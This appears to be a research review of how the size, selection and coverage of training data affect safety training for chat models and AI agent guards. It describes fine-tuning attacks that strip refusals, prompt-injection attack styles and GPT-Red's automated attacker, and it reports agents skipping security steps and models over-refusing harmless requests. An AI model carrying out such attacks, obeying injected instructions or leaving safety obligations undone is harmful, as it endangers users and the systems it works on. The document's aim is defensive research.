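The smallest training set in this literature contains a single example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral-7B, and from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on one question, "How can I bypass system security checks?", paired with a short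 refusal. The rates fell to 0%, 16.4% and 10.0%.

The repair still worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. It had almost no effect on performance on other tasks. Llama's score at writing database queries, which it had learned in a separate fine-tuning run, stayed at 98.3. Adding more safety examples made the model only slightly safer, and the query scores began to drop. For this kind of repair, the returns seem to run out after the first example.

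The choice of example mattered. On Llama-2-7B, where damage had raised the attack success rate to 95.2%, two general refusals each brought it to zero, and a third brought it to 0.3%. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about tailored financial advice left it at 15.2%.

To explain the effect, Zhang and colleagues split the safety example's gradient in each layer into independent directions and ranked them by strength. The top 20 directions, out of thousands, held 86% to 95% of the gradient's energy (the sum of squared strengths), depending on the model. They also compared the main directions for one general refusal with those for the average of all 256 candidate refusals. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means the directions coincide. The 256 refusals therefore push the model in nearly the same way, so one of them can have most of the effect of all 256. The analysis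 also implies that the number of training steps should depend on how many directions matter and not on the size of the model, and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

This is a clear mechanism for early saturation, but there are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to teaching an agent. One is that the original models were already safe. Repair returned them to about their original level of safety or slightly better, and Mistral still complied with one attack in six. The selection method also depends on that earlier safety, because it picks the example that brings the damaged model's answers to harmful prompts closest to those of the original. A developer teaching an agent to handle files safely for the first time has no safe original to use as a reference.

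The refusals also all share nearly the same target. "Sorry, I can't help you" is the right reply to thousands of harmful questions, and a model can commit to it in its first few words. Safe actions by an agent have much less in common. In one task the agent should ask which John the user means, in another it should check whether a file already exists, and in a third it should ignore an instruction hidden in a web page. 256 examples like these are unlikely to all push a model in one direction, though nobody seems to have measured this.

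If one example can restore a behavior that 100 examples removed, the behavior may be only shallowly trained and easy to damage again. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a GPT model. A developer would want to know whether an agent trained on a small set stays safe after later rounds of ordinary training, which can't be determined from a test run immediately after safety training.

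### Which hundred examples

*DataRx* studies a milder and more common kind of damage. Companies fine-tune chat models for ordinary tasks such as translation or answering medical questions, which often makes the models less safe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven such tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 ordinary ones. Each run therefore included about 70 to 100 safety examples, enough to test fairly whether the choice of examples matters in a small set.

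To find what the model is missing, the selection method first averages the model's internal activations over 100 harmful requests with refusals, and again over 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. It then gives any new answer a refusal score based on which average the answer resembles more. For each candidate example, the method scores the dataset's answer and the model's own answer, and subtracts the second score from the first. A large difference means that the example contains a refusal the model wouldn't have produced.

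The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven jobs, in percent. BeaverTails and Aegis are two public safety datasets.

| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

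Random examples from BeaverTails were worse than no examples, while selected ones were better than none. This strongly supports the claim that quality can matter more than quantity. But using a better source helped more than selecting examples from a poor one. Random examples from Aegis were clearly better than the best selection from BeaverTails for Llama and Mistral, and at least nearly as good for the other models.

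Much of the benefit with BeaverTails also came from simple data cleaning. One competing method keeps only harmful requests that receive a refusal and balances them across types of harm, without considering what the model has already learned. For Llama it reached 27.9%, about two-thirds of the way from random selection's score to *DataRx*'s. Some of the discarded examples were bad. In one low-ranked "safety" example, the answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food starts to provide help.

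Zhang and colleagues also tested the principle on its own. They sorted harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the answered prompts made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. This is nearly the reverse of the weighting in *AgentDoG 1.5*, which favors targets the model has almost reached. The two methods don't strictly contradict each other, since one ranks training examples and the other weights targets, but there is no settled definition of a "good" example yet.

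Increasing the share of safety data from BeaverTails made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small amount produced most of the safety gain, and in some cases a larger share raised the attack success rate again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples. Models that became safer also generally refused more harmless requests.

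### Half the data against all of it

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report results for one training method at several sizes, which the other studies do not. They used direct preference optimization to train chat models whose refusals had been removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

Their method sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three stages. To judge difficulty, it compares the model's own answer to each prompt with the safe and unsafe answers in the dataset. A pair is easy if the model's answer is already closer to the safe one. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate, so that about 71% of the stage's pairs are in use by the halfway point. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for measuring change in the next stage.

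The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three outside benchmarks. The full training set has roughly 8,700 pairs.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Curriculum, half the pairs | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| Curriculum, three-quarters | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 |

For Llama, half the data beat the full set, but that comparison changes the training method as well as the amount of data. It shows that the curriculum is better, but is weak evidence on whether more data helps. The last three rows keep the method fixed. Llama's results barely change between half the pairs and all of them, which looks like a plateau from about 4,400 pairs. Qwen's rate of harmful responses falls by 42 points over the same doubling, so a developer who had tried only Llama and concluded that half the data was enough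 would have been badly wrong about Qwen.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and Kumar and colleagues found elsewhere that runs on Qwen can differ by several points. That's too little to explain a 42-point drop. Three further runs on about 7,400 pairs averaged 13.3%, which is between the results for three-quarters of the pairs and for all of them. However, some of the drop may come from the extra updates that a larger set brings.

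Kumar and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a larger, noisier dataset of 45,175 pairs. The curriculum with half the data beat standard training with all of it on both models. They take this as a sign that the method uses data more efficiently as the dataset grows. But half of that dataset is about 22,600 pairs, roughly twice the size of their entire first dataset.

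## The case for large generated pools

The case for large pools starts from the variety of work that agents do. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes the Shanghai laboratory's first guard for agents, classifies risks by 8 sources, 14 kinds of failure and 10 kinds of harm. That makes 1,120 combinations, and the generator can use roughly 10,000 tools to build scenarios for each one. A set of 1,000 examples can't include every combination even once, let alone with different tools.

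Rare situations matter because agents run so often. If a trap appears in one task out of 10,000, an agent that handles a million tasks a day will meet it about 100 times a day. A random sample of 500 tasks has only a 5% chance of containing the trap, while a sample of 50,000 has a 99% chance. But generators don't have to sample at random. A developer who knows about the trap can ask for it, and *AgentDoG* deliberately keeps some rare combinations of risks. The argument for volume is therefore strongest for traps that nobody has thought to list.

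Generating large sets is also practical, even when much of the output is discarded. *AgentDoG*'s automatic checks kept only about 52% of the generated trajectories.

Small experiments can also make data look less useful than it is. A developer who stopped at 500 training pairs would have missed nearly all of the gain on the chat safety curve from Guan and colleagues.

### Spotting what an agent left undone

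The clearest gains from larger generated pools in agent safety come from a guard that looks for missing actions. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that most guards look for actions an agent shouldn't have taken. They trained theirs to find unfulfilled obligations, which are safety-critical actions that a task required but the agent never performed.

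In one example, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a program for managing backups. The functional tests passed and the agent stopped. But it hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so a login cookie could keep working after it should have expired. Every action in the record was acceptable, so a guard that only checked for forbidden actions would have missed the omission.

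Such omissions seem to be common. SusVibes, a benchmark of coding tasks, tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Among working solutions by the model GLM-5.3, 56.9% failed to meet an obligation and 30.0% involved a forbidden action, according to labels from another language model.

To make training data, Feng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write 10,000 templates. Each one contains a task, its circumstances, the safety requirements and a list, which can be empty, of the obligations the agent will fail to meet. In one template, the agent needs a decrypted copy of an encrypted backup to restore missing invoices, and it is obliged to delete that copy afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote trajectories to fit the templates, inventing the tool results. The final set has 40,000 trajectories, an average of four per template.

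Because the list comes before the trajectory, the labels don't depend on the generator's ability to spot omissions. Writing a trajectory that leaves out a known step is probably easier than noticing a missing step in an existing trajectory. The results support this, since the trained guard found more obligations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test, by contrast, uses records of real runs. Feng and colleagues collected 5,684 trajectories from agents working on established software benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol selected and labeled the relevant ones. Two experienced software engineers then independently checked 360 candidates. They agreed on the complete list of obligations 82.2% of the time, resolved most disagreements by discussion and discarded the ambiguous cases. Of the 240 trajectories that remained, 120 had no unfulfilled obligations and the other 120 had 339 in total.

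The table shows results, in percent, on the half with obligations. Recall is the share of the 339 obligations that the guard found, and precision is the share of its answers that were right. Exact match is the share of the 120 trajectories for which its list was complete and had no errors.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 15.34 | 51.49 | 0.83 |
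| Qwen3-8B, 5,000 examples | 32.45 | 70.06 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, 40,000 examples (ObligationGuard) | 57.52 | 82.98 | 21.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.79 | 86.63 | 9.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97 | 73.45 | 9.17 |

When trained on 5,000 examples, the small guard was worse than both commercial models. With 40,000, it had higher recall and more exact matches than any of the 14 existing models in the comparison. It also raised fewer false alarms than before training, correctly returning an empty list for 89% of the trajectories without obligations, up from 73%.

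*AgentDoG 1.5* selected about 1,000 examples to train its guard, which found only 1.8% of the obligations. The guard was trained to recognize unsafe behavior, not to list missing steps, so this isn't a fair test of small training sets. But it shows that skill at one kind of safety judgment may not carry over to another.

### What the size curve can and can't show

Going from 5,000 to 40,000 examples takes three doublings, so recall rose by an average of 8.4 points per doubling and exact match by 5.6. Feng and colleagues also trained guards on 10,000 and 20,000 examples, and all three measures improved at every size. Returns per example still diminished, since the first 5,000 examples raised recall by 17 points and the next 35,000 raised it by 25.

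The total rise from 6 exact matches to 26 is much too large to be chance, but 120 trajectories are too few to show reliably whether the gain per doubling was shrinking. A difference of 5.6 points in exact match is about seven trajectories, well within the noise for a comparison of two guards.

Part of the rise may come from longer training. Feng and colleagues trained every guard for two passes over its data in batches of 32, so the one with 5,000 examples received about 310 updates and the one with 40,000 received 2,500. It is also unclear how many templates the smaller sets included, because they don't state how they drew those sets. A random 5,000 of the 40,000 trajectories would include about 4,100 of the 10,000 templates. If they kept the trajectories from each template together, 5,000 would include only 1,250 templates. The curve could therefore reflect anything from a 2.4-fold to an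 eightfold increase in the number of templates.

To test what the templates add, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol write tasks, trajectories and labels for a second set of 40,000 examples without planning them first. A guard trained on this set reached 45.43% recall, 74.40% precision and 8.33% exact match. With the same generator and number of examples, the templates raised recall by 12 points and exact match by 13 points.

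If each doubling of templated data brings the average gain, the 40,000 unplanned examples were as useful as about 15,000 templated ones by recall, and only about 7,600 by exact match. A developer with a poor generation method could therefore need several times as many examples to get an equally good guard. But templating didn't fully make up for a small dataset, since the guard trained on 5,000 templated examples did worse than the one trained on 40,000 unplanned ones.

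Feng and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to stating the requirements and obligations before writing the trajectory, which should make the labels more accurate. Planning 10,000 situations may also produce more varied tasks than asking repeatedly for complete examples. The experiment can't separate the two effects. They also tried only one dataset size without templates, so the gains from unplanned data may level off earlier.

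The gains appeared across different models. After training on the same 40,000 examples, recall was 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 63% for a 14-billion-parameter one and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, which had started below 1%. The trained 4-billion-parameter model had more than double the recall of the untrained 14-billion-parameter one, which scored 19%.

ObligationGuard also made a coding agent safer. When the agent tried to finish one of 186 SusVibes tasks, it received the guard's list of missing actions and could then continue working. Without help, the agent produced code that was both working and secure on 6.5% of tasks. This share rose to 8.1% with a general reminder to recheck for safety problems, 12.4% with advice from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.1% with advice from ObligationGuard. The share of working solutions hardly changed.

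Claude and ObligationGuard differ by only five tasks here. Across the six guards in this experiment, recall on the obligation test had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the agent's safety gains. The extra recall from more training data would plausibly benefit agents too, but the experiment didn't include the guard trained on 5,000 examples.

### Adversarial training at production scale

OpenAI has made the largest documented commitment to generated safety training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that existing collections of prompt injections are too small, so models trained on them overfit to those attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. They therefore train a model, GPT-Red, to produce attacks, which OpenAI uses to train the models it releases.

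The scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach ordinary skills, such as web research, reading email and calendars, and coding. To turn a task into a safety scenario, the system pauses the agent at a chosen point and lets the attacker alter one piece of untrusted material, such as a search result or a downloaded file, before the agent resumes. The attacker earns a reward if it makes the agent do something harmful within the rules of the exercise, while the agent earns one if it ignores the interference and completes the original task. Every new capability task can therefore become a safety scenario, so the pool can grow as agents take on more kinds of work.

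Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks alongside ordinary tasks. OpenAI kept scenarios from a 2025 public competition out of training, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in those scenarios succeeded. That success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks in one hard category, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

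Wallace and colleagues also held out entire datasets, the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks and everything involving agentic coding. GPT-5.6 ended up resisting more than half of the attacks in each group, and 89% in the group where it did best. The gains therefore extend beyond its training scenarios, although many held-out attacks still worked.

This evidence is especially relevant because it concerns an agent model and not just a guard. But it doesn't show how results change with the number of scenarios, because Wallace and colleagues don't report how many they used or what a tenth as many would have achieved. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

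Their smaller experiments suggest that volume alone wouldn't have been enough. Defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a fixed one. A learning attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defender fixes old ones, so its examples are in effect selected for what the defender can't yet do. But an attacker trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and adding many different defenders helped keep the attacks varied.

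### Training sets above 100,000

The longest size curve at this scale is for chat safety and comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The paper introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 synthetic prompts with answers. About half the prompts are harmful requests, and the rest are harmless ones that look similar. Both halves include direct requests and requests that use elaborate disguises people had tried on real chatbots.

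The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 300,000 ordinary examples mixed with different amounts of this data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled and the percentage of disguised harmless requests that it refused.

| WildJailbreak examples | Direct harmful, fulfilled | Disguised harmful, fulfilled | Disguised harmless, refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
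| 20,000 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 40,000 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 80,000 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 160,000 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 200,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain came with the first 20,000 examples. On direct requests, the later improvement is six prompts out of 159, which could be chance. The test of disguised requests has 2,000 prompts, enough to show that the drop from 4.3% to 1.7% is real. However, these requests resemble the training data, so the drop shows progress on familiar kinds of attack.

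Larger sets also reduced over-refusal, from 11 of the 250 disguised harmless requests to 4. The mix of harmful and harmless examples probably explains this, since the model refused 54% of these requests when the researchers trained it on only the harmful half. A large pool can make a model safer without making it overcautious if the number of harmless examples grows along with the number of harmful ones.

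The largest set of this kind for agents is in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group. It trains guards on 935,405 user requests and 274,034 agent responses, written by 74 language models and translated into many languages. Each English example can appear in up to three languages, so the number of distinct situations is smaller.

The Ant Group team compared the full set of requests with two subsets of 484,862 and 451,156 examples. On new requests, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 93% and 97% with either subset, and the full set added 0.2 to 1.7 points. On requests adapted from other benchmarks, including AgentDojo and AgentHarm, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.4.

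Doubling the data helped little at this scale, but the comparison is limited evidence about the effect of dataset size. The two parts come from different generation methods, so combining them changes the mix as well as the amount. The guards also judge one message at a time and never have to follow an agent through a long task, which is where ObligationGuard has difficulty.

*AgentDoG* describes a dataset of more than 100,000 whole trajectories. It doesn't make clear whether this counts trajectories before or after the checks that rejected almost half, and it reports no guard trained on a smaller portion. The same laboratory later trained the guards in *AgentDoG 1.5* on about 1,000 selected examples. It also changed the base models and the training method, so comparing the two projects doesn't show whether the larger dataset was necessary.

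Other datasets exceed 100,000 only when counted in certain units, such as steps. *Safactory* (2026) has 158,196 steps of agents operating a computer, but they come from 10,496 trajectories, some of which cover ordinary skills instead of safety.

No known study measures how an agent model's safety changes with training set size at 100,000 scenarios or more. The closest evidence for agents comes from experiments that vary the number of environments, but these use far fewer.

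### Which tasks reward volume

These results suggest that generating more scenarios helps with hard recognition tasks but does little for simple refusals. Each unfulfilled obligation calls for a different answer, so a stock refusal isn't enough. Obligations are also hard to track. Five strong models had an average recall of 58% on trajectories with one obligation and 24% on those with five. Recall was also lower when the agent had taken many more actions since the obligation arose.

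Comparing three curves shows that the division is real but less sharp than it looks. The last column is based on the assumption that enough data would eventually remove every error.

| Task | Training examples | Error rate | Points gained per doubling | Share of errors removed per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model refusing disguised requests (*WildTeaming at Scale*) | 20,000 to 200,000 | 4.3% to 1.7% | 0.8 | 24% |
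| Chat model resisting an attack on its refusals (Guan and colleagues) | 500 to 63,094 | 33.3% to 9.9% | 3.4 | 16% |
| Guard finding missing actions (Feng and colleagues) | 5,000 to 40,000 | 67.6% to 42.5% | 8.4 | 14% |

The guard gained about ten times as much per doubling as the WildJailbreak model in percentage points, but less as a share of the remaining errors. The refusal curve looks flat because the first 20,000 examples had already removed most of the errors, though later examples kept reducing the rest. For a product that handles millions of requests, cutting the failure rate from 4.3% to 1.7% could justify adding 180,000 more examples.

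The slower proportional decline in errors on missing actions fits the power law. The exponent α is about 0.4 for the disguised requests and 0.2 for the obligations, which suggests that rare situations account for more of the guard's errors on obligations. That task needs large training sets because each batch of examples fixes only a small share of the remaining errors. These estimates are rough because the models, tests and ranges all differ.

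Recognizing danger is sometimes easy. *SingGuard-NSFA* trains guards to do this, and their performance stays nearly flat as training data grows, probably because the danger is usually visible in a single message. The guards in *AgentDoG 1.5* fall between the easy and hard cases. They judged whole trajectories well, but even the best guard usually couldn't name the type of failure. More data might keep improving the diagnosis long after the verdicts stop improving.

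If each doubling of the number of examples kept removing 14% of ObligationGuard's remaining errors, halving those errors would take about 900,000 examples. That would cost around $90,000 at SafeAgent's cost of ten cents per example. The projection goes far beyond the measured range, and it holds only if the generator can keep producing situations that the guard hasn't already learned to handle.

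## Whether the kinds of risk have all been covered

A generator that works from a fixed list of risks eventually runs out of new kinds of situation to write. After that, adding scenarios only provides more examples of the same kinds. If an agent learns mostly from the first few examples of each kind, its safety should level off at about the point where the generator has gone through the whole list. Whether this explains a plateau depends on coverage, the share of relevant kinds of risk and situation that the training set contains.

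### How fast a pool works through a list

The generator in *AgentDoG 1.5* uses lists of 15 sources of risk, 21 kinds of failure and 11 kinds of harm. Taking one entry from each list gives 15 × 21 × 11 = 3,465 possible combinations.

Suppose that every combination is equally likely and that the draws are independent. One draw misses a given combination with probability 1 − 1/3,465, so N draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/3,465)^N. The expected share of combinations that appear at least once is

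C(N) = 1 − (1 − 1/3,465)^N

The same formula works for pairs, such as the 315 pairs of a source and a failure.

| Scenarios | Share of all combinations that appear | Share of source–failure pairs that appear | Average examples of each kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 27% | 5 |
| 500 | 13% | 80% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 96% | 48 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 100% | 476 |
| 28,705 | 99.97% | 100% | 1,367 |

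A random set of 1,000 scenarios, about as many as the Shanghai laboratory used for its guard, would miss three-quarters of the combinations of source, failure and harm, but it would include dozens of examples of each source, each failure and each harm. A random set of 28,705, as many as the laboratory used for its agent, would miss only about one combination.

If a model can learn about sources, failures and harms separately and combine them itself, 1,000 training scenarios are enough to cover the list. If it has to be trained on each combination, coverage should keep improving until about 10,000 scenarios and then barely change.

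Real pools are less even than this. The laboratory trimmed the most common categories but didn't make them all the same size. Uneven sampling mainly delays coverage of the last combinations. If half of the combinations received 90% of the draws, coverage would be 23% at 1,000 scenarios, 72% at 10,000 and 90% at 28,705. Some combinations may make no sense, which would leave fewer to cover. The laboratory also chose the guard's 1,000 examples by their estimated usefulness rather than at random, so they could cover more or less than 25%.

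The most questionable assumption is that each combination of three labels is one kind of situation. The pool also includes 5,973 tools and tool servers. Counting each combination separately for each tool or server gives about 20.7 million kinds, which no training set could cover. Most of those distinctions probably don't matter, since deleting a folder carries the same risk in two file managers. But deleting a folder and deleting a customer's account may call for different precautions, even if both have the same three labels. A developer has to decide which differences matter before claiming that a pool covers every kind of situation.

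### Estimating how much is missing

When nobody knows how many kinds there are, a developer can still estimate how often the generator will produce a new one. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, n₁, and the total number of examples, N:

chance that the next example is a new kind ≈ n₁/N

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If many kinds appear only once, there are probably many other rare kinds that haven't appeared yet. In a pool of 10,000 scenarios drawn from the 3,465 equally likely combinations, about 558 combinations would appear exactly once. The estimate would be 558 divided by 10,000, or about 5.6%, which matches the share of combinations still missing.

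The match isn't a coincidence. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

This is exactly the chance that a draw is of a kind not seen in N − 1 earlier draws. The method doesn't require the kinds to be equally common. It does require independent draws, so filters that remove duplicates or trim common categories would distort the count. It also requires a consistent way to decide whether two scenarios are the same kind. If every change of name or tool counts as a new kind, the estimate will stay high however repetitive the scenarios become.

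Even a perfect estimate can't reveal a risk that the generator never produces. The laboratory's first list had only 1,120 combinations, so an even sample of 100,000 trajectories would have contained about 89 examples of each. Because no combination would have appeared just once, the Good–Turing estimate would have been zero, even if the list left out some risks.

The laboratory then extended the list for two newer kinds of agent. OpenClaw agents keep information between sessions and can act through several communication channels. Codex agents edit code and run commands. The additions include bypassing a required approval, contaminating an agent's saved memory, and planting malicious instructions in a code repository. If all of the old categories carried over, the old combinations make up only 32% of the new list, so extending the list would have cut the coverage of a complete pool from 100%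 to 32%.

The guards' results on the two new kinds of agent don't show how much that gap matters. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* classified 84.0% of OpenClaw trajectories and 80.0% of Codex trajectories correctly, but only after further training on trajectories in those formats.

### Leaving out types of harm

Gaps in coverage matter less if training on some risks also protects against others. Zhou and colleagues tested this with SafeAgent, which sorts risks into ten types, mostly by the harm they cause. They left some types out of training, tested the models on them, and reported the results for five pairs of types, such as financial loss and illegal activities.

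The models trained on other types of harm trailed those trained on all ten types by only 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points. On the ToolEmu scenarios, they were 28.2 points safer than untrained models and 3.6 points less safe than fully trained ones, so they achieved nearly nine-tenths of the gain from full training.

Missing risk types do not appear to be the main limit on SafeAgent. With all ten types in the training set, the models still acted unsafely in 22% to 42% of the ToolEmu scenarios. If leaving out a type worsens the result by less than 4 points, most of those failures must have another cause.

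The gap is uncertain, though. Each test set has 50 scenarios, or about ten per pair of risk types, so the four models together give about 200 attempts per test set. Even if these were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two safety rates near 70% would be about 9 points. The true drop in the safety rate from leaving out a type could be zero or more than 10 points.

Scenarios that omit a kind of harm can also still teach the behavior that prevents it. In SafeAgent, an agent with a command line can lose data, one that also has a Twitter account can leak private files, and one with access to a bank account can lose money. In each case, the agent may need the same habit of checking what a file contains before acting. An agent that learned this habit from data-loss scenarios could use it to avoid financial loss without having seen an example of financial loss.

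A more demanding test would leave a source of risk out of training. SafeAgent's user instructions can be ordinary, vague or malicious, and its tool results can be ordinary or malicious. A developer could train an agent only on vague instructions with ordinary tool results, then test it on tool results containing malicious emails. Transfer would probably be weaker, because learning to ask a user which file to delete does little to teach an agent to ignore an attacker. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test.

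The test scenarios were also familiar in other ways. SafeAgent's own pipeline generated one of the two test sets. Other researchers wrote the tasks in the other set, ToolEmu, but GPT-4o simulated the tools and judged the agent's actions in both sets. None of the selected ToolEmu scenarios has a malicious user instruction.

### New environments and new attacks

For prompt injection, researchers can test unfamiliar environments and unfamiliar attacks separately. Mou and colleagues did both, using ToolHazard's 60 training environments and 1,040 samples. They kept 28 other environments for testing. More than half of these concern health, such as hospital billing and sleep tracking, compared with about a tenth of the training environments. The subject matter was therefore quite different, although both sets include an online shop's review system with the same name.

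The trained models were also tested on AgentDojo, which a different team built by hand. The table compares untrained models, models trained on the same kind of tasks without attacks, and models trained on the full ToolHazard data. Figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success, ToolHazard's test | Attack success, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
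| Qwen3-4B | None | 25.1 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Without attacks | 32.4 | 13.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Full | 22.8 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 36.1 | 29.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without attacks | 19.3 | 27.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full | 18.1 | 18.3 | 52.1 |

Full training cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo by half for the smaller model and by more than a third for the larger one. Both models also completed more of the harmless tasks. Training without attacks barely changed the attack success rate, so the drop came mostly from practice at resisting attacks rather than better tool use.

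The smaller model's attack success rate fell by 7 points on AgentDojo and by 2 on ToolHazard's own test. If the models had learned only the quirks of ToolHazard's generator, they should have improved more on ToolHazard's test. The AgentDojo result is better evidence of transfer than another test from the same pipeline would be.

But AgentDojo was partly familiar to the models. Its office, Slack, travel and banking settings resemble some of the training environments, which include a shared drive, a team messaging platform, hotel booking and a banking database. Mou and colleagues also note that AgentDojo uses one of the six attack styles in their training data. The software was unfamiliar to their models, but the kinds of work and attack may not have been.

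In an experiment on unfamiliar attacks, Qwen3-8B was trained on three of the six styles and tested on the other three. The held-out attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the untrained model and 26.9% against the trained one. Training on all six styles lowered the rate only slightly further, to 25.5%.

Covering half of the attack styles lowered the rate nearly as much as covering all of them, but most of the improvement came from training without any attacks. That training had already brought the rate down to 28.8%, which accounts for 8.4 points of the 11.7-point improvement. The first three attack styles added 1.8 points and the other three added 1.5. The test has 87 tasks with three attacks each, and these 261 cases are too few to distinguish gains this small from chance. The test can't show that attack training transfers well, because attack training of either kind barely helped on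 it.

The held-out attacks also resemble the training attacks. One training style presents the attacker's instruction as an important message from the user, to be carried out before the original task. Two of the three held-out styles open in much the same way and then add a ready-made tool call or a fake conversation, so a model could recognize them by their openings. An attack with none of this wording would better test whether the model had learned to distrust instructions in tool results.

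### Adding environments by the hundred

Two studies varied the number of training environments over a wide range and measured how well agents completed ordinary tasks. Their curves show how coverage of environments affects learning, but coverage may affect safety differently.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments by collecting data from the web and writing tools to work with it. They trained agents on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It climbed steeply from 10 to 100 environments and again from 100 to 500, then more slowly.

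About half of the average rise came from one web search test, where the score went from 7% to 47%. The slowdown is also partly due to the uneven spacing of the environment counts, since there are 5.6 doublings between 10 and 500 environments but only two between 500 and 1,978.

Still, the timing fits the coverage explanation. The researchers sorted their environments into 50 categories. If these were equally common, a random 10 environments would include about 9 of the categories, 100 would include about 43, and 500 would almost certainly include them all. The fastest improvement would then have come while new categories were still being added to the training set.

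The later gains suggest that the categories don't capture everything useful about an environment. Two booking systems may have different rules, and an agent could learn from both. But the gains may instead have come from additional tasks. *Agent-World* doesn't state whether the number of tasks stayed the same as the number of environments grew.

The researchers also tried to find and fill gaps directly. They tested the agent on new tasks in environments from every broad category, and a diagnostic model identified the environments where the agent did worst. They then generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses and trained the agent again. On a test of operating a database, the 14-billion-parameter agent improved from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and 38.1% after two. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of using software tools, it went from 52.4% to 54.9% and then 55.8%.

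This approach doesn't need a complete list of skills in advance, because the agent's failures show where it needs practice. But the gains had already shrunk by the second round, and the experiment lacks a comparison with the same number of untargeted tasks. The diagnosis can also only find weaknesses that show up in the available environments, which is a version of the Good–Turing blind spot.

Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a less regular curve in *ToolVerse*, a separate project from SafeAgent. They trained Qwen3-8B on up to 422 environments and tested it on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL. Scores are percentages.

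| Training environments | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27.87 | 28.88 |
| 100 | 27.33 | 35.00 |
| 200 | 27.57 | 35.75 |
| 300 | 32.12 | 36.00 |
| 422 | 32.37 | 37.50 |

On τ²-Bench, the first 200 environments had no measurable effect, and the next 100 raised the score by 4.6 points. A developer who tested only on τ²-Bench and stopped at 200 would have concluded that adding more environments was useless. On BFCL, the first 100 environments provided most of the gain, and the score never plateaued.

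Coverage could explain the difference. Perhaps the first 200 environments covered what BFCL tests but included little that resembled customer service, and the next hundred included more. This is a guess, because *ToolVerse* doesn't identify which environments caused the jump.

The jump could also be partly luck. Each score is the average of four test runs, which reduces chance variation in testing but not in training. The training method also affected scores on τ²-Bench. With all 422 environments, variants of the method scored from 27.33% to 32.37%, a range slightly larger than the jump. So the training method, as well as the number of environments, could keep the agent at its starting level.

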